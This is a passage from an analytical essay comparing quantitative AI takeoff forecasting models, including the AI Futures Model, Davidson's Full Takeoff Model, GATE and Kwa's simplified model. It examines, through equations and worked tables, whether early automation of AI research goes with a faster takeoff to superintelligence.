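where G is the human and AI labour on one task. This is a CES function like Davidson's, with ρ at −2, so automating a fraction x of the tasks multiplies coding labour by at most 1 / (1 − x)^1.5. Many coders working in parallel get in each other's way, and the model takes the square root of L to allow for this. The result, K, is roughly how fast coding gets done.

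Faster coding helps only if the company has the chips to run its experiments. The number of experiments it gets through, X, is

X = (α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where C is the computing power for experiments raised to the power 0.65, and ρ is about −0.155. The constant α depends on how much faster research would go if coding labour were unlimited. The forecasters are very unsure about this, with a 90% range from 2 to about 200 times as fast.

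The table shows the calculation for three values in that range. The calculation assumes fixed computing power and unlimited AI labour for the automated tasks, and starts with C and K both equal to 1.

| Coding tasks automated | Coding labour | Coding speed | Experiments, if the limit is 2 | Experiments, if the limit is 20 | Experiments, if the limit is 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
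| 90% | 32 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 32 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 5.5 |

In the middle case, a thousandfold increase in coding labour lets the company run only about three times as many experiments. Much faster progress has to come from more computing power or from *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results.

The model gives a median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations higher, a taste of 3.7. An AI's taste is

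taste = 3.7^(z / 3.1)

where z is its distance above the median researcher in standard deviations. This distance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, and the slope of that line is one of the model's most important inputs. AI replaces the researchers it outperforms, and the company's overall taste is the average of everyone who remains, human or AI.

An AI 9.3 standard deviations above the median would choose experiments 50 times as valuable as a median researcher's. One reader of the model doubted that the pattern holds so far beyond any human. The modellers had 12 survey responses suggesting that each standard deviation raises the value of the experiments chosen by about the same proportion near the top of the human range as lower down. Twelve responses are thin evidence even for humans, and they have no bearing on an AI at 9.3 standard deviations. The model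 does include an upper limit on taste, so the gains eventually level off.

The last equations close the loop:

research effort = taste × X

growth rate of S = S^(−β) × research effort

effective compute = training compute × S

Here S is software efficiency, as before, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The full model has 33 parameters, whereas the model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8.

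### Why the median takeoff needs more chips

If coding and computing power stop improving once AI has automated all AI research, only better taste can speed up progress. Taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, and Lifland's median inputs make m about 0.248 and β about 0.315. Each doubling of software efficiency then raises taste by 19% but makes further progress 24% harder, so software improves a little more slowly than before.

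Taste doubles only after about four doublings of software efficiency. By then the slowdown has built up, and the next doubling of taste takes longer than the last by the ratio b, which the AI 2027 takeoff simulation also used:

b = 2^(β/m − 1) = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

If m is larger than β, b is below 1 and each doubling is shorter than the last. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity, and it happens in 38% of runs with Lifland's inputs. The median b in AI 2027 was about 0.7, and most of the difference comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. The modellers had hardly any direct evidence for this rate, so they based the new estimate on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures. In the AXRP interview, Lifland calls the rate the most important parameter for a fast intelligence explosion and says essentially nobody has studied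 it publicly.

A median b of 1.2 doesn't mean that the median takeoff stalls. More chips help both by training models with better taste and by running more experiments. If computing power is the main limit on experiments, software progress keeps accelerating as long as

(m + 0.65) × growth of compute > (β − m) × growth of software efficiency

With Lifland's medians, 1 OOM of extra compute offsets the slowdown caused by about 13 OOMs of software progress. This is why many runs without a taste-only singularity still reach superintelligence within a few years, and why those runs depend heavily on how fast compute is growing when takeoff begins.

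### The published joint result

With Lifland's inputs, b is below 0.7 in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of the runs that reach the superhuman coder in 2027. Runs with b below 0.7 are about 2.6 times as likely as the other runs to reach it that year. Takeoff starts when the superhuman coder arrives, so the result can't come from including takeoff time in the arrival date.

The rise from 17% to 35% allows a very rough estimate of the correlation between arrival date and b. The model gives a 9% chance that the superhuman coder arrives before the median date in AI 2027's time-horizon forecast, which was in 2027, so the 2027 runs probably sit around the 7th percentile of arrival dates. If the ranks of arrival date and b followed a bivariate normal distribution, the correlation would be about 0.4. The link would then be moderate, and many early arrivals would be followed by slow takeoffs and some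 late ones by fast takeoffs.

The modellers didn't state how many runs reached the superhuman coder in 2027, and they gave no matching percentage for late arrivals, where the link could be stronger or weaker. A more important weakness is that b doesn't measure takeoff duration, because it leaves out improvements in coding and growth in compute. Growth in compute probably strengthens the link between arrival and duration, so the true correlation between the date of the superhuman coder and the length of takeoff could well be above 0.4.

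### Inputs that act before and after the superhuman coder

One of the AI Futures Project's two explanations for the result is that some inputs make automation more powerful both before and after the superhuman coder. In the table of coding tasks, for example, when AI does half the coding, research is 1.3 times as fast if unlimited coding labour would speed it up 200 times, and 1.05 times as fast if the limit is 2 times. When AI does 99% of the coding, the figures are 5.5 and 1.3. A draw with the higher limit therefore brings the superhuman coder forward a little and speeds up what follows much more. A low β also speeds up progress in both periods, because ideas get harder to find more slowly.

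This part of the link is probably modest. Automation can move the arrival date much only if it speeds up research noticeably before the superhuman coder arrives, and with Lifland's median inputs, software research is sped up by a factor of only 1.1 in late 2025. The AI 2027 arrival simulation had much larger speedups before the superhuman coder. The new model's median-input arrival date is five years later, and its smaller speedups account for about two of those years.

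The other explanation is that the modellers specified a correlation between the inputs for how quickly coding improves and those for how quickly research taste improves. Their announcement of the model doesn't include the size of this correlation, so it doesn't show how much of the jump from 17% to 35% the correlation produces, which could be most of it. The worked example showed how much a correlation between inputs can add, and both inputs have large effects here. If a one-standard-deviation change in coding progress moved arrival by five years, and a similar change in taste progress moved takeoff by two, a correlation of 0.3 would add 3 to the covariance. Three shared inputs that each moved both arrival and takeoff by one year would add the same amount.

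The assumption is plausible because coding and choosing experiments draw on some of the same abilities, so an AI that learns one quickly may learn the other quickly too. Halstead reasons this way in the August 2026 revision, treating early signs of human-level research taste as evidence that human-level coding is also closer. But as with Davidson's correlation between the training requirement and the gap, the link in the simulation's results comes from a belief that the forecasters put in. Somebody who thinks taste is a separate skill, and that coding benchmarks give little evidence of it, should expect a weaker link than the published one.

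### Slower compute growth after a late start

Compute growth links arrival date to takeoff duration even if every input is independent. Lifland explains in the AXRP interview that growth in both compute and the human research workforce will slow a lot in the 2030s if companies haven't built AGI by then. He mentions this because it lengthens the tail of late arrival dates, but a takeoff that begins after the slowdown would also have slower compute growth.

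Suppose AI research is fully automated, software improves by 1 OOM a year, and the other values in the inequality above are Lifland's medians. If compute grows by 0.4 OOMs over the next year, the pace of software progress nearly doubles, but if compute grows by only 0.1 OOMs, the pace rises by about 5%.

A discussion of the model among its readers and developers produced a direct test. One reader noticed that an input meant for the arrival date also changed the takeoff. The input sets how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. At 0.90, takeoff from the automated coder to superintelligence took 2.7 years, and at 1.00, where the doublings don't get any easier, it took more than 4. One of the developers guessed that takeoff was slower only because it started later. If so, any other time-horizon input that delayed the automated coder by the same amount should lengthen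 takeoff by the same amount too. The developer then moved the model's sliders to find out:

| Settings | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 0.99 times as hard as the last | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Present doubling time of 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Longest required horizon, each doubling 0.95 times as hard | July 2038 | August 2042 | 4 years 1 month |
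| The same, with a present doubling time of 6 months | August 2040 | November 2044 | 4 years 3 months |

Takeoff takes almost the same time whichever time-horizon input delays the automated coder, because the model uses these inputs only to set the effective compute that the automated coder requires.

The test doesn't show that compute growth is the cause, though. The developer realised soon afterwards that a higher requirement also stretches the S-shaped curve for coding automation, so AI coders may be improving more slowly when takeoff begins. Each setting in the table changes both the start date and the curve. The developer guessed that compute growth matters more but hadn't checked. Moving the same sliders while holding compute growth constant would separate the two effects. Each test also runs a single trajectory with the other inputs fixed, so the tests show the direction of the effect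 but not how much of the correlation in the full simulation it explains.

The model probably exaggerates this effect because it leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, which Lifland considers a serious omission. In his own forecast, he raised the probability of a takeoff shorter than three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because he expected automated chip research and a more automated economy to speed up takeoff in runs where research taste alone isn't enough. He raised the probability of a takeoff under a year only from 26% to 30%. Extra chips would shorten slow takeoffs most, and slow takeoffs are more common after late arrivals, so including those chips would weaken the correlation.

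### Inputs that mainly move one of the two

The model's largest uncertainties mostly affect either arrival or takeoff, not both. In the modellers' sensitivity analysis, the date of the automated coder depends most on how much easier successive time-horizon doublings get, followed by the present doubling time and the horizon required. The time from the automated coder to superintelligence depends most on the slope of research taste. The table also includes other inputs that can lengthen takeoff beyond six and a half years. The large effects come from the sensitivity analysis, and the rest are inferences from the equations.

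| Input | Effect on date of automated coder | Effect on takeoff duration | Link it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon growth and required horizon | Large | Moderate, through the later start | Positive |
| Slope of research taste | Small | Large | Little by itself |
| Research speedup from unlimited coding labour | Moderate | Large | Positive |
| Growth rate of software efficiency in 2024 | Small | Large | Little |
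| Research taste of the first automated coder | Small | Large | Weakly positive |
| Distance from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything | None | Large | None |

The software growth rate hardly affects the arrival date. The model takes as given how quickly time horizons have grown in calendar time, so if software has improved faster than people thought, each doubling of the horizon must have taken more effective compute. The automated coder then requires more effective compute too, which largely offsets the faster progress.

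The slope of research taste may create a link in the other direction. The model draws the first automated coder's taste separately, so for a given draw, a steeper slope means that earlier AI had worse taste and helped less. That would delay the automated coder and shorten the takeoff after it. The effect should be tiny, since AI counts towards the company's taste only once its own taste is better than that of some human researchers.

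Without the imposed correlation between coding and taste, the most important input for arrival and the most important input for takeoff would therefore produce nearly unrelated results. Both inputs are also very uncertain. In Lifland's model, the 90th percentile for the automated coder is 2062, and most of that spread comes from time-horizon inputs that affect takeoff only through its starting date. This spread weakens any correlation that the shared inputs create, as uncertainty about the training requirement did in the toy model. The imposed correlation matters so much because it directly links the two largest sources of uncertainty.

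### Could a late takeoff be faster?

Kokotajlo wasn't convinced by the positive correlation in the model he had helped build. Part of him thought that if AGI takes a long time, takeoff should be extremely fast, because vast amounts of compute will be available by then and the first methods to reach AGI will use it inefficiently. He said he wanted to think about it more.

The equations contain the first of these effects. When takeoff begins, the growth rate of software depends on how much computing power the company has, as well as on how fast that power is growing. A hundred times as many chips for experiments makes research up to 20 times as productive (100^0.65). But software has also improved during the wait, and the S^(−β) term makes each further improvement harder. With β at 0.315, a hundredfold gain in software efficiency cuts the growth rate to a quarter of what it would have been.

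Whether the late takeoff starts faster depends on which has grown more. The two effects cancel if software has improved by about 2 OOMs for every OOM of extra compute:

0.65 / 0.315 ≈ 2.1

If compute and software each improved by 2 OOMs during the delay, the late takeoff would start nearly five times as fast as an early one. If software improved by 4 OOMs and compute by 2, the late takeoff would start at about the same speed as an early one and then accelerate less, because compute would be growing more slowly by then. The AI Futures Project reports that software accounts for most of the progress towards AGI in most of its runs, which puts those runs near the point where the two effects cancel. In the slider tests, takeoff lasted longer when the automated coder arrived around 2040, so the accumulated compute evidently wasn't enough to prevent a slower takeoff.

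It could be enough if the delay had a different cause. The sliders delay the automated coder by raising the effective compute it requires, and software keeps improving in the meantime. If software research stalled for a decade while companies kept building data centres, compute would accumulate without ideas getting harder to find. Takeoff could then be very fast once research resumed. A government that paused AI research without limiting chip production might create the same conditions.

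Kokotajlo's other reason is harder to test because the model cannot represent it. The model uses one β for all software research, and S can only increase. A new approach to AI that first worked through brute force would leave researchers with many easy improvements to make, as if part of S had been reset. If a new approach undid 3 OOMs of accumulated difficulty, software would improve about nine times as fast at first. The model might overstate the positive correlation because it assumes that late AGI comes from the same line of research as early AGI, only further along. This seems to be the better of his two arguments. It applies most to the latest arrivals, where a change of approach is most likely to have happened.

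He estimated the distribution of takeoff durations in his published forecast by eye, moving some probability from the slow end to the fast end. He didn't pair the durations with arrival dates, so the forecast doesn't show how the two are related.

### What the 2026 revisions change

The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward in April 2026. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. They mainly changed the time-horizon inputs, assuming faster doublings and a lower requirement for the automated coder. In the model, changes to these inputs affect takeoff only by starting it sooner, while compute is still growing quickly, so they should shorten it slightly.

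The August revision changed more of the model's structure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two huge weaknesses of time horizons: nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate. The revision therefore added two other ways to estimate the effective compute an automated coder requires. One uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and the other uses the revenue of the leading AI developer. Each forecaster chooses how to weight the three methods, and all give uplift the most weight.

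The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The time until the automated coder is then

doubling time × log₂((uplift at the automated coder − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives, and a doubling time of 5 months. These put the automated coder 21 months after August 2026, or around May 2028. His estimate of present uplift is a compromise between very different sources. A METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2, but probably underestimated the effect because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated 4 in an internal survey, which is probably too high.

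The revenue method assumes that revenue rises exponentially with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points. The forecasters extend this relationship to the revenue they expect the leading company to have when it first builds an automated coder. All three methods gave similar dates.

Disagreement about the target affects the arrival date much less when the target is defined by uplift. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, delays Kokotajlo's date by less than four months. Lifland's range for the required time horizon in AI 2027 had a far larger effect. The shared inputs should account for more of the variation in arrival dates when there is less uncertainty that affects arrival alone, which would strengthen the correlation. But if fewer runs arrive very late, fewer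 takeoffs begin after compute growth has slowed, which would weaken it. The correlation also depends on the one the modellers imposed, which they originally described as a link between coding and taste. They don't mention whether it also connects taste to the new uplift and revenue inputs. If it doesn't, runs that use those methods would lose much of the link.

A correction to the calibration probably also weakens the link. The earlier version assumed that current progress was as fast as it would be with human researchers alone. The AI Futures Project dropped this assumption because AI now speeds up research noticeably. If AI already accounts for much of today's fast progress, then today's time-horizon trend reflects more growth in effective compute than the earlier version assumed, and the automated coder requires more effective compute. Inputs that make automation powerful therefore bring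 arrival forward less than before, although they still shorten takeoff.

The same revision simulates the leading company's training runs explicitly. An algorithmic discovery used to improve the company's AI immediately, but now the company must first train a model that uses it. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs rarer. The Pearson correlation should fall a little, because the shortest takeoffs, which tend to follow early arrivals, move closer to the average. The rank correlation might hardly change, since adding three months to every takeoff, for example, would not change their order.

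The forecasters also reconsidered research taste after seeing early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research, a new AI research group, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did about as well as human experts. Lifland and Halstead used these results to set their inputs, and Kokotajlo kept his because they were already high. The table estimates b for each forecaster by scaling Lifland's December value of m in proportion to the slope and to the logarithm of the ratio between top and median taste. It keeps β and everything else at Lifland's December medians, so the last column is approximate.

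| Forecaster | Taste slope | Taste of top researcher relative to median | Approximate b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4 | 0.89 |

By these estimates, Halstead's and Kokotajlo's median runs have a taste-only singularity, while Lifland's falls just short of one. Takeoff depends less on new chips when b is below 1, so the slowdown in compute growth should lengthen late takeoffs less for Halstead and Kokotajlo than for Lifland. The correlation between arrival date and takeoff duration may therefore differ among the forecasters, even though they share a model. The only published joint figure uses Lifland's older inputs.

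The August text does not update the 17% and 35% figures or give a correlation coefficient. However, Halstead's reweighting of runs by arrival date uses the joint distribution. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%. This required giving about twice as much weight to runs in which the coder arrives after 2035, which also gave more weight to their longer takeoffs, before he applied a separate cap on takeoff length.

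The forecasts had moved again by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with roughly 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even the earliest forecast, Kokotajlo's, gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

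This revision has a different kind of cause from the one in April. Faster time-horizon growth would suggest that the automated coder is closer, but would provide little evidence about what happens afterwards. A large speedup from AI before research is fully automated is evidence about the feedback loop. The model runs that best fit such a speedup are those with powerful automation, and in those runs takeoff should be faster as well as earlier.

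## Comparing the models on common definitions

Only the AI Futures Project states outright that early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff in its simulations. The sign of this relationship is inferred by comparing published percentiles for Davidson's model, and from the equations alone for GATE.

| Model | Start of takeoff | End of takeoff | Samples its inputs? | Published joint result | Sign of the link | Main inputs behind it |
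|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate all of them | Yes, with imposed correlations | A chart without a coefficient | Positive, inferred from percentiles | Training requirement, room to enlarge training runs; the effective FLOP gap pulls the other way |
| GATE | User's choice, such as 20% of all tasks | All tasks, including physical ones | No | None | Probably positive, inferred from equations | Training requirement, early investment |
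| AI 2027 simulations | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Yes, but separately for arrival and takeoff | None | Undefined | None in common |
| AI Futures Model | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Yes, with an imposed correlation | Doublings shorten quickly (b below 0.7) in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of those with a superhuman coder in 2027 | Positive, stated by the modellers | Speed of coding and taste progress, power of automation, growth of compute |

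The three positive signs are weaker evidence than they look because the models have a lot in common. GATE and the Full Takeoff Model take their training requirement from the same report by Cotra, and all three models use similar equations for research and automation. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Erdil and Besiroglu, who built the later models, had given Davidson feedback on his model.

### Two correlations in one world

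Suppose AI reaches four milestones in this order: it can automate 20% of cognitive tasks, it replaces a company's coders, it can do all cognitive work, and it becomes superintelligent. Davidson's takeoff runs from the 20% milestone to all cognitive work. The AI Futures Model's takeoff starts later, when AI replaces the coders, and ends at superintelligence.

The takeoff periods in Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model may overlap only briefly. In Davidson's main simulation, the median date for fully automating AI research is late 2042, about five months before the median for all cognitive tasks. His definition of AI research includes choosing experiments as well as coding, so an automated coder would come somewhat earlier. Even so, much of the takeoff in the AI Futures Model probably happens after Davidson's has ended.

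Davidson expects AI to go from matching human professionals to superintelligence in less than a year, because it would multiply the labour available for software research by more than ten. The first doubling of software efficiency might then take a month or less. But this estimate is mostly a side argument in his report, and the AI Futures Project points out that neither Davidson nor Epoch AI designed their model to simulate this period well.

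Three invented runs show how much the choice of milestones can matter:

| Run | AI can do 20% of tasks | Automated coder | AI can do all cognitive tasks | Superintelligence | Davidson's takeoff (years) | AI Futures takeoff (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2034 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2027 | 2030 | 2031 | 2034 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2027 | 2032 | 2033 | 2034 | 6 | 2 |

In these runs, later arrival goes with longer takeoff by Davidson's definitions (a correlation of exactly 1) and with shorter takeoff by the AI Futures Project's (exactly −1). The runs describe a world where Kokotajlo's suspicion is right and companies that reach full automation late have enough spare computing power to finish quickly. Both correlations would be correct, but a planner could infer little about one from the other.

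Even within Davidson's simulation, the median takeoff duration depends on which milestones are used, as his longer figures for AI research showed. He also measures takeoff as the time it takes the world economy's growth rate to rise from 5% to 20% a year, which has a median of 2.4 years.

Comparing the models properly would require saving the date of every milestone in every run, then measuring the time between the same two milestones in each model. The AI Futures Model's closest equivalent to Davidson's endpoint is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, this means AI that could do 95% of American remote jobs. However, TED-AI only needs to be able to do a tenth of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power, whereas Davidson requires enough computing power to replace everyone.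 The modellers also describe their conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough.

### Runs that do not finish by 2100

Davidson's takeoff percentiles exclude the 11% of runs in his main simulation that don't reach full automation by 2100. Runs in which takeoff starts late and goes slowly are especially likely to be excluded, which tends to weaken a positive correlation between arrival date and duration. If the two followed a bivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, dropping the latest 11% of arrivals would reduce the correlation to about 0.43.

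Some of the dropped runs definitely have slow takeoffs. Takeoff starts by early 2088 in 90% of runs, but only 89% finish it by 2100. So at least about 1% of all runs (roughly 100) must spend nearly 12 years in takeoff without finishing. Only about a tenth of the takeoffs that Davidson counts last that long.

Other dropped runs may combine a high training requirement with a narrow gap, which delays AGI but shortens takeoff. If most of the dropped runs were of this kind, leaving them out would make a positive correlation look stronger. The published percentiles are not enough to determine which kind is more common.

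The missing runs also affect the comparison between Davidson's two simulations. The one with the lower training requirement is missing between 1% and 10% of its runs, compared with 11% for the main one. If every missing run in the main simulation had a slow takeoff, including them would raise its median takeoff duration from 2.9 years to roughly 3.5. The difference in takeoff duration between the two simulations might therefore be larger than the difference between their published medians.

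The AI Futures Project's joint result largely avoids this problem because it compares values of b. The modellers calculate b from a run's inputs, so even a run that never reaches superintelligence has a value. Runs of the Full Takeoff Model could similarly be classified by whether takeoff lasts less than three years. This works for any run where takeoff starts before 2097, even if takeoff doesn't finish by 2100.

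### Automated hardware research and missing data

AI can improve chips in Davidson's model and in GATE, but not in the AI Futures Model, where the supply of computing power follows a fixed schedule. In GATE, AI improves chips only through its effect on the wider economy, whereas in Davidson's model AI also does hardware research.

Davidson's results show how much this can matter by the end of takeoff. Ten years before full automation, the median time for computation per dollar to double is 3.1 years. Two years before, it is 1.2 years, and one year before, it is 0.3 years, or a tenfold improvement every year. The model includes a delay for upgrading or building factories, so new designs don't become available immediately.

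Hardware automation has two opposing effects on the correlation. It mostly shortens the slow takeoffs that tend to follow late arrivals, which makes the correlation less positive. But uncertainty about how quickly hardware research produces improvements affects progress both before and during takeoff, which makes the correlation more positive. The AI Futures Model leaves out both effects.

The more important difference may be how a late start affects takeoff. In Davidson's model, more capable AI attracts investment and speeds up hardware research in any year, whereas the AI Futures Model assumes that computing power will grow slowly in the 2040s even if takeoff starts in 2040. A late start should therefore lengthen takeoff more in the AI Futures Model, and part of that model's positive correlation between arrival date and takeoff duration comes from assuming that chip production wouldn't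 respond to AI. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that leaving out this response makes its probability of a takeoff shorter than ten years too low.

None of the three models treats training data as a separate input. According to *GATE*, this could make its automation dates too early, especially for tasks that AI can learn only through physical experiments. The AI Futures Model in effect assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, and Lifland moves his arrival forecast later partly because it might not. Adding a random data shortage that lasted throughout a run would delay arrival and lengthen takeoff, which would strengthen the positive correlation. A shortage that companies solved before they built the automated coder would delay arrival without slowing takeoff.

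### Halstead's adjustments

For his August 2026 forecast, Halstead made three changes to the AI Futures Model runs, including measuring takeoff from the automated coder to TED-AI instead of to superintelligence.

To allow for automated hardware research, he gave each run a maximum takeoff length, drawn with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. In the August revision by Lifland and colleagues, he writes that modelling this research properly would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely. His cap only halves the probability of a takeoff longer than five years, because a run can still draw the ten-year limit or no limit. It cuts the probability of a takeoff longer than two years by a quarter, and of one longer than ten years by three quarters.

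These reductions are proportionally the same for every arrival date. If 10% of early arrivals and 50% of late ones had takeoffs longer than five years, the cap would halve these figures to 5% and 25%. Long takeoffs would still be five times as common after late arrivals, but the difference in probability would fall from 40 percentage points to 20.

The cap also adds noise, which weakens both the rank correlation and the Pearson correlation. A run with a late automated coder and a 30-year takeoff has a one-in-four chance of getting a two-year takeoff instead, a combination that may be rare in the original simulation. Halstead probably weakens the link too much by drawing the cap independently of the rest of the run. AI that is slow to improve at software research will probably also be slow to improve at chip design, so slow runs should tend to get higher caps.

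He also set a minimum takeoff of six months in a randomly chosen quarter of runs, to allow for steps in AI research that companies can't speed up by doing more work in parallel. The minimum lengthens only a quarter of the takeoffs that would have lasted less than six months. Since the fastest takeoffs tend to follow early arrivals, it moves some early runs closer to the average duration. No takeoff gets more than six months longer, so the Pearson correlation should barely change. The rank correlation could fall a little more, because a takeoff lengthened from one month to six now ranks behind every takeoff between those lengths.

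Finally, he reweighted the runs by arrival date so that takeoffs following a late automated coder count for more. The spread of durations among those takeoffs stays the same. The next table combines the reweighting with the cap. Its shares of runs are approximately Halstead's, but its probabilities of a long takeoff are invented.

| Automated coder arrives | Share of runs in the model | Share after reweighting | Takeoff over five years, before the cap | Takeoff over five years, after the cap |
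|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 70% | 60% | 10% | 5% |
| 2030 to 2034 | 20% | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| 2035 or later | 10% | 20% | 50% | 25% |

Reweighting alone raises the overall probability of a takeoff longer than five years from 18% to 22%, and the cap then lowers it to 11%. If the three arrival periods are scored 0, 1 and 2, and takeoffs are scored 1 when they last more than five years and 0 otherwise, the correlation between arrival period and takeoff length is 0.35 before either change. Reweighting raises it to 0.39, because arrival dates become more spread out while the probability of a long takeoff in each arrival period stays the same. The cap then lowers it to 0.26.

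With these figures, Halstead's adjustments weaken the correlation overall but leave it clearly positive. He published the resulting distribution of dates for TED-AI but no correlation or conditional comparison. The reweighting may also be out of date, because the November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues give a much lower probability that automated coders arrive after 2035.

### A simpler model without research taste

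Part of the AI Futures Model's positive correlation comes from an imposed link between coding and research taste. METR researcher Thomas Kwa published a simplified version in February 2026 that helps show what correlation remains without that link. It does not model research taste separately, and it draws its main assumptions independently. It also rules out superexponential growth in time horizons, where each doubling is easier than the last. Kwa notes that varying this feature alone can move the automated coder's arrival in the AI Futures Model from 2028 to 2049.

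The model is small enough to write out in two lines:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S and β mean the same as in the AI Futures Model. C is computing power, L is the number of human researchers, and α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help, respectively. f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and it reaches one half when effective compute, C × S, equals E. A higher v makes automation rise faster as effective compute grows. Dividing L by 1 − f reflects people moving to the tasks AI can't do, as in Davidson's model.

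Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032. He presents the model as a forecast of arrival, not of the takeoff to superintelligence. Forecasting the takeoff would require some account of superhuman research taste. But his equations allow a rough calculation of the time between 50% and 99% automation. The table starts with the midpoint of each input's range, then changes one input at a time.

| Input that changes | AI can do 50% of research tasks | AI can do 99% | Years between |
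|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2026.6 | 2033.1 | 6.5 |
| Fast automation (1/v = 1.5) | 2026.3 | 2028.9 | 2.6 |
| Slow automation (1/v = 4.2) | 2026.9 | 2038.3 | 11.4 |
| Ideas get harder to find slowly (β = 0.3) | 2026.5 | 2030.1 | 3.6 |
| Ideas get harder to find quickly (β = 1) | 2026.6 | 2035.5 | 8.9 |
| AI could already do 50% of tasks in January 2026 | 2026.0 | 2032.1 | 6.1 |
| AI could do only 25% of tasks in January 2026 | 2027.3 | 2034.3 | 7.0 |

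Later arrival at 99% goes with a longer transition for all three inputs, so a positive correlation doesn't require research taste, superexponential growth or an imposed correlation between inputs. Most of the variation comes after the 50% milestone, which always falls close to the present. Much of the correlation therefore depends on defining arrival as the end of the transition.

The share of tasks that AI could do in January 2026 changes how soon the transition starts but not how much effective compute it takes. Starting 1.3 years later still makes the transition almost a year longer, because Kwa assumes that growth in computing power and research staff slows after 2029. Growth also slows in Davidson's model once companies can no longer raise the share of chips they use for one training run, and in GATE once the initial investment boom has passed. In all of these models, a temporary period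 of fast growth shortens early takeoffs, so their positive correlations partly reflect the same assumption.

The speed of automation is the most surprising entry, because 1/v plays much the same role as Davidson's effective FLOP gap, yet a wider gap brings full automation forward in Davidson's model and delays 99% automation in Kwa's. In Kwa's model, going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 3 OOMs of effective compute if 1/v is 1.5 and about 8 OOMs if it is 4.2. The effects differ because Davidson fixes the effective compute needed for full automation, so a wider gap lowers the compute needed for earlier milestones, while Kwa fixes what AI can do today, so a wider gap raises the compute needed for later ones.

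The gap therefore raises or lowers the correlation depending on which end of the scale the modeller treats as known. In 2023, AI could automate almost nothing, so Davidson had little choice but to anchor on estimates of what full automation would require. Now that forecasters can estimate how much AI already speeds up research, Kwa's approach seems more natural. The AI Futures Project moved in the same direction in August 2026, when it began estimating the automated coder's requirement from present coding uplift and the growth rate of that uplift. If those estimates are held fixed, uncertainty about how much further AI has to go should add to the positive correlation.

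Kwa's results also partly support Kokotajlo's doubt. In runs that reach 99% automation around 2030, each human or AI coder has much less computing power for experiments than today, while in runs that reach it around 2035, each has about as much. A shortage of this computing power could therefore slow the next stage, from automated research to superintelligence, more when automation arrives early than when it arrives late. That would work against the positive correlation, but Kwa's model ends too early to measure this effect.
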